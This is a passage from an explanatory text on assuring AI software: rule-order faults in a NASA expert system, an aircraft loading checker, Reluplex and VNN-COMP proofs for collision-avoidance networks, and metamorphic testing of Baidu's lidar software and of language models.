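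Tools such as EVA and KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, could trace whole chains in this way, but they treated the rules as statements of logic and ignored the procedure that chooses among them. Given the two rules about leaks and cooling failures, such a tool would find that low pressure and high temperature together imply both diagnoses. The running program reports only one diagnosis, and the tool would not show that the order of entry determines which. Preece considered such checks less effective for programs that use rules to carry out a procedure, as the backpack program did.

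Rushby and Crow found seven of the 11 entries on their final list of errors by static analysis, using the CLIPS checking tool, text searches and a close reading of the code. Two rules had the same name. One rule recorded the fact "checking thruster" where the rest of the program used "checking thrusters". Four facts were recorded but never used. A language that makes programmers declare the permitted facts could have rejected the misspelling immediately.

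Two other groups tried out their tools on the program. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes a trial of EVA. EVA translated only the logical content of CLIPS rules, so it would have been unable to detect that the program relied on their order in the file. Preece reports in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* that COVER, a tool from Concordia University and Bell Canada, found ten anomalies in the program.

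### Which methods find which faults

Preece reviewed five studies of how well such methods worked, including Rushby and Crow's. He considered theirs interesting but not reliable evidence about the methods. The faults they found were real, and the total number in the program was unknown, so nobody could calculate what share each method had caught.

Researchers can calculate the share of faults detected if they plant the faults themselves. At the University of Minnesota, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai introduced plausible mistakes at three stages in the development of a 41-rule system for manufacturing computer chips. The table gives the percentage of faults from each stage that each method detected.

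| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checks | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Tests based on the program's structure | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Tests based on its required function | 75% | 92% | 62% |

The conditions of this comparison favoured testing, which appears far superior to static checking here. The system was small enough to test exhaustively, which large systems rarely are, and the static checker could only compare rules in pairs.

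Static checkers did better in an experiment by the American company SAIC with two systems for the nuclear power industry. People who used a checker found almost twice as many planted faults as those who only read the rules, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. Users of VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the faults. The experiment did not include running the systems on test cases.

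A study at the University of Savoie combined the two approaches. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet planted faults in three copies of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace equipment, then ran two static checkers and a test-case generator on each copy. Each tool alone found at least 27% of the faults in every copy, and the three together found at least 61%. Less than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. The methods therefore seem to complement each other, although Preece cautioned that three altered copies were too few for statistical confidence.

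Planted faults are also limited, because researchers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of. The backpack program's reliance on rule order surprised even the people looking for faults in it. Rushby and Crow's study is a poor basis for comparing success rates, but it uncovered a kind of fault that a list of typical mistakes might have left out.

### An ordinary procedure written as rules

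While studying the program, Rushby and Crow concluded that it was not AI software in any meaningful sense. It carried out a fixed sequence of tests and looked up the expected results, without searching for a solution or using rules of thumb. It was therefore of limited use for trying out Rushby's minimum competency requirements, which he devised for programs whose full task nobody could specify.

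To test this conclusion, they rewrote the program in BASIC, a simple conventional language, leaving out the tests of tanks and thrusters. The BASIC version took about 100 lines. The corresponding part of the original took 97 rules and 1,467 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Much of the difference came from 72 nearly identical rules that compared commands with thrusters. CLIPS had no convenient way to write the comparison once and reuse it, and people writing dozens of similar rules by hand make slips like the one in the four gyroscope rules.

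The notation also made omissions harder to notice. In a conventional language, a programmer who writes a test usually specifies what happens if it succeeds and if it fails. The BASIC program, for example, compares the command with each one it knows and prints an error message if none fits, so it rejects missing and multiple commands. A rule, by contrast, specifies only what to do when its conditions hold. If they do not, the interpreter moves on to other rules, and a case that nobody considered appears nowhere in the text.

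The comparison is not entirely fair to CLIPS. Rushby and Crow wrote their version after months of work on the original, so they already understood the task and many of the program's faults. They also did not check their version's behaviour for every command. McDonnell Douglas had built the original only as a demonstration and had not tested it thoroughly. BASIC programmers can also forget to handle a case, but the dependence on rule order would not have arisen in BASIC, where the programmer states the order of the steps explicitly.

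Someone who tidied up the backpack program by moving the recovery rules to the top of the file would have disabled its backup tests without changing any rule. Rushby and Crow called it "a dangerous delusion" to think that one could understand and change rules without considering the order of execution, a claim that advocates of rule-based languages often made.

An earlier comparison also suggests that hand-written rules were part of the problem. Rushby describes two programs Pearce studied for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. The first had 110 hand-written rules. A static checker found seven problems in them, and the program diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures correctly. For the second, a computer generated 75 rules from a model of how the power supply worked. The checker found no problems, the program diagnosed all 14 failures correctly, and development took half as long.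 Fourteen correct diagnoses are still weak evidence, because even if the failures had been a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 19%. But engineers could also check the model, which was easier to understand than the rules.

This remedy requires someone to know how the equipment works or what procedure to follow. Engineers knew both for the backpack, whereas MYCIN's developers had no comparable model of a patient with meningitis. Rushby and Crow suspected that other NASA expert systems were also ordinary procedures written as rules, since most examples in a CLIPS textbook were. They recommended that NASA re-examine any rule-based program intended for critical use and consider rewriting it conventionally if the task did not need rules.

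## Aircraft loading and collision avoidance: stating how badly a system may perform

Engineers could write down exactly what the astronaut backpack's diagnostic program should do. For tasks that nobody can specify completely, Rushby suggested at least specifying precisely the worst performance that the buyer will accept. A separate program can sometimes check this minimum, as in his example of a system that plans how to load military aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved similar minimums for neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each proof covered every input within a stated range. Some took days, but the best solvers now need less than two minutes. The method still requires someone to express the minimum in terms of the network's numerical inputs, which is far harder when those inputs are the pixels of a photograph.

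### Service, desired competency and minimum competency

Rushby used the term "service requirements" for requirements that do not depend on the system's expertise, such as its speed. If some of them depend on a ready-made rule interpreter, the developers also need a precise specification of the interpreter. The backpack program relied on an order of rules that its interpreter's documentation did not guarantee.

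Competency requirements concern the expertise itself. The desired competency is how well the system should perform, usually compared with people. In one of Rushby's examples, the system should diagnose a machine's faults as competently as the factory's experts. He accepted that such requirements might have to remain vague and incomplete. He compared the minimum competency requirement to a safety specification, and expected that people's acceptance of AI software for critical uses might depend on proof that it met this requirement.

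For the engine adviser with the two conflicting rules, the desired competency might be to advise as well as an experienced flight engineer. The minimum competency might be never to recommend shutting down the only working engine. A programmer could enforce that minimum with a few lines of code, without settling which of the two rules is right.

### Checking a loading plan

Rushby's own example was the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), an expert system from SRI that planned how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. Crews sometimes unload by parachute in flight, and the aircraft's balance shifts both when they move a heavy item through the aircraft and when they drop it.

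The best possible loading plan is hard to define, and it is harder to confirm that AALPS has found it. The minimum requirement is much clearer. The aircraft's balance must stay within certain limits at every stage of unloading. Rushby pointed out that another program could test this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

A loaded aircraft's centre of gravity is the sum of each weight times its distance from the nose, divided by the total weight. In an invented example, an aircraft weighs 80 tonnes, its own centre of gravity is 20 metres from the nose, and the combined centre must stay between 19.0 and 21.2 metres. It carries a 12-tonne vehicle and a 6-tonne vehicle, and each must move to a ramp at 32 metres before the crew drops it. Plan A puts the heavy vehicle at 22 metres and the light one at 12, and drops the heavy one first. Plan B puts the heavy vehicle at 18 metres and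 the light one at 28, and drops the light one first.

| Stage | Plan A: centre of gravity | Plan B: centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Fully loaded | 19.8 m | 20.2 m |
| First vehicle on the ramp | 21.0 m | 20.5 m |
| First vehicle dropped | 19.4 m | 19.7 m |
| Second vehicle on the ramp | 20.8 m | **21.6 m** |
| Second vehicle dropped | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |

Plan B looks better balanced at take-off, but it breaks the limit when the heavy vehicle reaches the ramp, because nothing is left at the front to offset its weight. In plan A, the light vehicle is still at the front at that point.

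The checker works without information about how AALPS chose a plan, so it avoids both difficulties with AI software. Testers don't need a panel of experts to judge whether the plan is safely balanced. The checker can also examine every plan before a crew uses it, so nobody has to infer from past tests how AALPS will behave on the next load, even if a slight change in one vehicle's weight leads to a completely different plan.

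This protection has limits. An aircraft with no cargo passes the balance check, so buyers still need to assess how good the plans are. If someone records a 12-tonne vehicle as weighing 6 tonnes, AALPS and the checker will both use the wrong figure. A balanced load could also be too heavy for part of the floor, and a checker would catch this only if someone had included that requirement. Someone must also decide what happens when the checker rejects a plan. Loading staff can make another plan on the ground, but a pilot who needs advice in seconds may have no alternative.

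### Replacing a table with neural networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It recommends one of five actions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can stay on course. When Katz and colleagues wrote about the system, its development had focused on a lookup table that lists the advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would not fit on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

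The prototype uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous recommendations and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores each of the five actions, and the prototype recommends the one with the lowest score.

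The table gives testers an oracle only at the points it lists, but the networks also respond to inputs between those points. Developers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were a random sample of real ones and all went well, they would indicate a failure rate of at most about one in 500,000. Even then, the tests could not rule out a small set of inputs that produces dangerous advice. A checker like the one for AALPS could compare each recommendation with the table during flight, but the aircraft would then still have to carry the table.

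### How Reluplex proves a property

Katz and colleagues stated each requirement as a region of inputs and a condition the network's outputs must meet there. Their solver, Reluplex, searches the region for an input that breaks the condition. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every input in the region, even though there are infinitely many.

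Each of a network's internal nodes adds up weighted values from the previous layer and passes on the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. This on-off behaviour makes the search difficult. With each node fixed as on or off, the rest is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to try.

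A network with two internal nodes shows how Reluplex avoids trying them all. The network takes one input, x. One node computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the solver must find an input that gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every value at 0 and repairs one inconsistency at a time:

- It raises the output to 0.5, as the query requires.
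- The two nodes must add up to the output, so it raises the first node's result to 0.5.
- That node needs an incoming sum of 0.5 to produce this result, so x must be 0.5.
- The second node's incoming sum is then −0.5, so its result stays at 0.

Everything now agrees, and the solver has found a suitable input without trying any combinations of on and off.

If the query instead requires an output greater than 1, the solver can prove that no input produces one. With x between 0 and 1, the second node's incoming sum is never positive, so that node always gives 0. The output therefore equals x, which cannot exceed 1. If x could range from −1 to 1, these bounds would not determine whether either node was on. The solver could then consider x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately and show that the output is at most 1 in both cases.

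Reluplex splits on a node only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the nodes, the bounds determined whether each remaining node was active or inactive.

### What the proofs found

The table summarises the ten requirements that Katz and colleagues checked. Some apply to many of the networks and others to only one. The times cover only queries that Reluplex answered.

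| Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same, after advice to turn | "Clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Holds for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 8 hours |
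| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 3 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
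| Intruder nearby after "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away after "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 6 hours |

Of the 171 combinations of network and requirement, Reluplex proved that the requirement held in 130, found violations in 36 and left five unresolved. For the single violation near the bottom of the results table, it found an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

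The other 35 violations are harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later found acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The requirement had seemed reasonable until the solver found inputs that broke it. A proof can show that a network violates its requirement, but people still have to decide which of the two is wrong, and they should be wary of excusing a failure after the fact.

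The regions can also be narrower than their descriptions suggest. The requirement about an approaching intruder applies only when the two aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and flying almost directly at each other, at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They would close that distance in less than a second. The proof does not cover the same encounter at 10,000 feet, about four seconds earlier, when a turn would have more chance of helping. Other requirements cover much larger regions, but no proof extends to inputs outside its own region.

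These requirements also concern the system's advice, not whether the aircraft collide. Showing that an aircraft following the advice will avoid the intruder requires a model of how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that had used such a model to analyse the lookup table.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

Reluplex can also prove that a network is stable around a particular input. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advice for every input x′ that satisfies

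|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i,

where i runs over the five measurements. All five may change at once, each by up to δ. The same δ applies to distances in feet and angles in radians, so it is a meaningful limit only if someone first puts the measurements on a common scale.

MYCIN's developers tested the program with a few coarser versions of its numbers. A proof of local robustness covers every combination of changes within the limit, including those that testers would not think to try.

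Katz and colleagues tested one network at five arbitrary points. At three of them, the network was robust for every δ they tried, up to 0.1. At another, Reluplex proved robustness for a δ of 0.025 but found an input within 0.05 that changed the network's advice. Larger regions took much longer to check. For one of the five points, the proof took six seconds for a δ of 0.01 and four hours for a δ of 0.1.

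Local robustness does not make the advice correct, since a network that always answered "clear of conflict" would be perfectly robust. A useful network must change its advice somewhere, and it cannot be locally robust close to that boundary. Testers therefore need to choose an acceptable δ for each point, which requires knowing which input changes should matter, just as deciding which of a patient's details should change a prescription does.

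A global version covers all inputs at once instead of chosen points. It compares two copies of the network and requires that whenever their inputs differ by at most δ, their scores differ by at most another small amount. This doubles the number of nodes, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

### What solvers can handle in 2026

Solvers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest among 13 tools that included 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. The queries use the same ten requirements as the 2017 work, so they include the five that Reluplex could not answer. Better hardware explains some of the improvement,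 since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also uses a different method, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs across a region of inputs and splits the problem when those bounds are too loose.

Networks that classify images remain harder to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 adjustable numbers each, whereas the two networks in one set of image queries have 2.5 and 3.8 million. The best tool solved 80% of that set and 63% of another set, which used networks trained for robustness. These percentages are not typical success rates, because the people who proposed the queries removed many easy ones from the first set and deliberately included very hard ones in the second.

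The solvers are also programs and can be wrong. Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results. In the 2026 competition, which deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a correct one, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner had one such error, and the tool with the most had 955. That tool's developer attributed its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

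The organisers could check a claimed violation by running the network on the submitted input and looking at the output, just as a separate program can check a loading plan. A claim that a requirement holds is harder to check, because there is no single input to try. The organisers could refute such a claim if another tool found a valid counterexample, or if the query came from a set with known answers. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

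Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. The tool had no recorded errors in the main part of the competition. Anyone can test its 1,161 counterexamples, so they are convincing regardless of who or what wrote the code, but accepting its 1,947 claims that a requirement holds takes much more trust in the program.

### When the inputs are pixels

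Engineers can write requirements for ACAS Xu because each input has a meaning. For example, they can write "distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet" as two inequalities. A camera supplies thousands of brightness values. A formula that picked out the combinations that show a pedestrian could replace the detection network, but nobody has written one.

Most of the competition's image queries avoid this problem by starting from individual labelled pictures. One set uses three photographs of road signs for each network and requires the answer to stay the same when each pixel changes by up to a fixed amount. Another requires a network to keep recognising an indoor object when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof covers slight variations of one photograph, but not a photograph of the same object taken from across the room.

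Even this limited guarantee is hard to obtain. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University evaluated networks trained for robustness on 10,000 small photographs. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, but the solver could prove robustness for only 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57.2% correctly, and the solver could prove robustness for 35.5%.

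Researchers at Stony Brook proposed queries that restore meaningful inputs. One network generates pictures of a vehicle from a chosen distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The solver treats the two as a single network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The best tools answered 20 of the 21 queries and found violations in 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the first network can generate, and these may not include every vehicle found on a real road.

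Sentences present a similar problem. In another set of queries, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing all their lists. The solver then checked whether the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A rewording not generated by the researchers may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the lists.

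### Learned components in aircraft

Collins Aerospace contributed a more practical aviation example to the competition. Its networks use sensor readings to estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component, so that airlines can replace parts when they wear out rather than on a fixed schedule. Engineers may not know the correct estimate for each set of readings, but they can require the network's estimate to stay within an expected range, or to move in a particular direction when certain readings change. Seven tools answered all 62 queries, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. The requirements set only minimum competency in Rushby's sense, since a network could satisfy them all and still make mediocre estimates.

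Collins proposed the example because aviation authorities expect rigorous methods of design and verification for safety-critical functions. Collins had already worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on a 2023 report about using mathematical proof for learned components. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has also worked on ED-324/ARP6983, a standard process for developing and certifying aircraft products that use machine learning.

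In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby instead recommend relying on the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler programs that can prevent harm when it goes wrong. A balance checker for AALPS would be a simple example. They recommend this because traditional assurance of a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

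Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that such a guard also needs reliable information about its surroundings. A conventional program can calculate a safe following distance for a self-driving car, but it needs the positions of other vehicles, which usually come from another learned component. They suggest combining different kinds of sensor and software, adding several layers of protection, and dividing the conditions of use into small, well-defined situations. These measures reduce reliance on any one learned component, but the guard can still fail if all the components fail to detect the same vehicle.

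## Obstacle detection in Baidu's driving software: testing without knowing the right output

A self-driving car has to detect the people and vehicles around it before it can calculate a safe distance from them. Many use lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and can produce more than a million points a second. Nobody can write down the correct list of obstacles for every scan. In early 2018, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun, of the University of Wollongong in Australia, tested the lidar software of the Chinese company Baidu without such lists. They added random points away from the road to recorded scans, then ran the software on both the original and altered versions. The software reported fewer obstacles in the altered version for 2.7% of scans when they added 10 points, and for 33.5% when they added 1,000.

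### A relation between two outputs

The two researchers used metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs stand in a required relation. Suppose a tester has no table of correct values for checking a program that calculates sines. The tester knows that sin(x) = sin(180° − x), so the results for 37° and 143° must agree. If the program mistakes degrees for radians, it returns −0.64 and −1.00. These differ, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing that the sine of 37° is 0.60.

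In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

R(x₁, x₂) ⇒ S(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the program, R relates the two inputs and S relates the two outputs. For the sine program, R is x₂ = 180° − x₁ and S is equality. Once someone has written the relation, a computer can generate and check as many pairs as it has time to run. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, considers this the method's main economic advantage, since the alternative is to pay people to label every test.

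In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) originally wanted to learn more from passed tests, which testers usually put aside. One of their examples is a faulty program that looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Each time it moves to the right half, it skips one entry too many. When asked for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly answers position 6. A tester can use that result to create two more tests, because the neighbouring numbers 18 and 40 must be at positions 5 and 7. The program fails both tests, reporting that the numbers are missing.

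Another of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. It has no practical oracle when the network is large, because it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if all the links run both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. Swapping the start and end points exposed a fault in their sample program.

A relation can also require the output to change. Adding a bankruptcy to someone's credit record should lower their credit score, and adding a restrictive keyword to a job search should not produce more results. In *AI-Driven Tools in Modern Software Quality Assurance*, Pysmennyi, Kyslyi and Kleshch (2025) show that the European job portal EURES returned more jobs after such a keyword was added. Relations of this kind partly answer Rushby's warning that sensitivity analysis is biased toward continuity,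 since the tester can specify when the output should change and in which direction. But someone still has to know what change to expect, just as a specialist has to know whether a skin lesion should change a prescription.

### Random points outside the road

Baidu makes its driving software, Apollo, available to other developers. Apollo's lidar software first uses a detailed map to discard points outside the drivable area, such as those from buildings and trees. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a third step draws a box around each one. The researchers tested the three steps together. Their relation, taken from Baidu's description of the first step, is that extra points outside the drivable area must not make an obstacle inside it disappear. For instance, an insect 100 metres away should not stop the software from detecting a pedestrian in front of the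 car.

The scans came from a recording Baidu's engineers made on the morning of 6 September 2017. For each amount of noise, the researchers picked 1,000 scans at random and ran the software on each with and without the added points, for 6,000 runs in all. A scan normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was less than 1% of the data.

| Points added | Scans with fewer obstacles, out of 1,000 | Share |
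|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% |

Cars disappeared from the results most often, followed by pedestrians and cyclists. In one scan, the software no longer detected three cars after the researchers added 1,000 points. In another, it no longer detected a pedestrian after they added only ten.

For convenience, the researchers compared only the number of obstacles in each pair of outputs. If one car vanished and a false obstacle appeared, the pair passed, so the relation may have failed more often than the table shows. A lower count also doesn't prove that the second output was the wrong one. If the software had mistaken a patch of road for an obstacle and the noise corrected this, the count would fall even though the result had improved. The examples of missing cars and a missing pedestrian show that real obstacles disappeared, but it is unclear from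 the counts how many of the 483 violations were like this.

These percentages are also a poor guide to how often a car would miss an obstacle on the road. All the scans came from one recording. The scanner produces roughly ten scans a second, so a detection missed in one scan might be lost for only a tenth of a second. Apollo has another component that tracks obstacles from scan to scan and might compensate for such a miss, but the researchers did not test it.

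Points scattered at random through the air don't look much like rain or dust either. But MetaLiDAR, a later tool designed to generate natural-looking scans, still revealed 181,547 inconsistencies in five lidar-based detectors. That total doesn't show how often the detectors fail, but it makes it harder to blame the Apollo results entirely on unrealistic noise. *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2023) reports that Apollo's camera software also detected obstacles inconsistently when the brightness of particular regions of a scene was changed.

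The researchers reported the lidar fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Nine days later, Apollo's perception team replied, "It might happen," and suggested fine-tuning the models on altered copies of existing data. MetaLiDAR's creators did make their detectors considerably more robust by retraining them on synthetic scans.

Baidu's reply implies that the neural network was at fault, but the first step should have removed the extra points before the network received them. Some points may have got through, or they may have affected the result in another way. The test could not distinguish these explanations because it compared only the final outputs. Terragni describes the same difficulty with language models. A programmer can trace a failed test of ordinary code to a particular place, but the cause of a metamorphic violation may lie somewhere in billions of learned parameters.

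### How small changes add up

Researchers had known for several years that learned classifiers could be unstable. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make neural networks misclassify photographs by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made such a change to a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 58% confidence. The network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Goodfellow's team argued that even a simple linear classifier is vulnerable if its input has many dimensions.

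Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If each value can change by at most e, the total can shift by as much as

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

An attacker achieves the full shift by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.001 and e is 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the maximum shift is 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the total represents the logarithm of the odds that the photograph shows a pedestrian, this shift could raise the probability from 32% to 68%, even though no value changes by more than 1% of its range. With only five inputs and weights of the same size, the total could shift by at most 0.00005.

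Random noise of the same size has far less effect because most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights have a size of 0.001 and each value goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the total typically moves by about 0.004, nearly 400 times less than in the attack. A classifier could therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise even if a damaging change exists within the same limits. Testers need to search for such a change using the network's weights, or prove that none exists, as Reluplex did for small regions around chosen inputs.

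Neural networks are not linear overall, but when each node either passes on its sum or outputs 0, as in the aircraft networks, the network follows a linear formula until some node switches. The calculation is therefore a reasonable guide to very small changes. It doesn't explain the Apollo violations, which random points were enough to cause. Each of those points also put a surface where the original scan had none, which is a large change to a few inputs rather than a tiny change to all of them.

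Developers can train networks to resist small input changes, but this training protects them only partly and can reduce their accuracy. In Konstantin Kaulen's evaluation, the network trained to resist larger changes classified fewer photographs correctly, and the solver could not prove that all of its correct answers were robust. Some of the unproven answers may still be robust, because failing to find a proof does not show that an attack would succeed.

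### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On 18 March 2018, the day before Baidu replied, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's lidar came from the same manufacturer as the scanner used for the Apollo recordings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but did not correctly predict her path.

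The software labelled objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or unknown. It predicted an object's path from its label and previous positions. But when the label changed, the software stopped using the previous positions, so it no longer had evidence of how the object had been moving. The table shows how this affected its predictions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
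| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

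Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her previous positions again, the software also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently labelled the person a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg one.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms, and then began only a gradual slowdown. A rough estimate from the NTSB's figures is that the car, travelling at about 45 miles per hour, needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits. It was still slightly farther away than that 2.5 seconds before the impact, so an earlier prediction might have allowed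 it to stop in time.

The changing labels were one of several causes. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and had not designed the software to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, so a mistaken label does less damage even if labels remain unstable. A metamorphic test could check for this kind of fault without anyone having to decide what the object was. The tester would give the prediction software the same sequence of positions with several different sequences of labels, and require that it never treat an object moving across the road as stationary merely because the label had changed. Testing detection on single scans, as the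 researchers did with Apollo, cannot reveal such a fault, because it arises only when the software combines several scans.

### False alarms

A metamorphic test can also fail because the relation it checks is wrong. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland tested a simulated drone by rotating its surroundings, which should not have affected its flight. In some orientations the drone had trouble landing. The researchers had rotated everything except the sun, so the scenes were not equivalent, and a shadow sometimes fell on the landing pad. The test still revealed a weakness in the drone's vision, which the researchers fixed with a sensor less sensitive to lighting.

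Such mistakes are especially common with language. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from earlier research and applies 36 of them to three language models: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tests changed the text a model had to analyse but not the instructions. The outputs violated the relation in 18% of about 561,000 tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%.

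The researchers then examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real errors and the rest false alarms. They had sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so these figures do not give the proportion of real errors among all the violations. *LLMORPH* (2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that the rate of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

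Many false alarms came from the altered inputs. One relation required a model to give the same answer after a misspelling, but the program that introduced misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. A model could correctly answer "son" one time and "successor" another when asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, and the comparison program treated this as an inconsistency. The sine relation has neither problem, because subtracting from 180° and comparing two numbers are both exact, apart from rounding.

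In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this ambiguity by altering statements in formal logic before translating them back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which is logically equivalent. A model had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown given some premises, and its answer was supposed to stay the same after the change. Across 3,091 pairs of questions, six models gave inconsistent answers between 20.8% and 29.4% of the time. Rewording the conclusion and replacing meaningful terms with abstract symbols had the largest effect, each changing the answer in about a third of cases.

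The team audited 360 of these violations and found five false alarms, or 1.4%. The true rate may be higher because another language model, GPT-5.4, screened the sample first and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged, so any false alarm it missed counted as a real error.

### Consistent mistakes

A program can satisfy a relation and still give wrong answers. One that returned the square of the sine would give 0.36 for both 37° and 143° and pass every test of that relation. Lidar software that never detected a particular pedestrian would also pass, because added noise could not remove her from results that had never included her.

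Two of the experiments with language models measured this problem, because the researchers had correct answers for comparison. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the model's answer to the original question was wrong but the relation still held. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore flagged only about 27% of the wrong original answers. In 11% of the tests, the relation failed but the original answer was correct. Some of these were false alarms, but others revealed errors on the altered question that checking the original alone would have missed.

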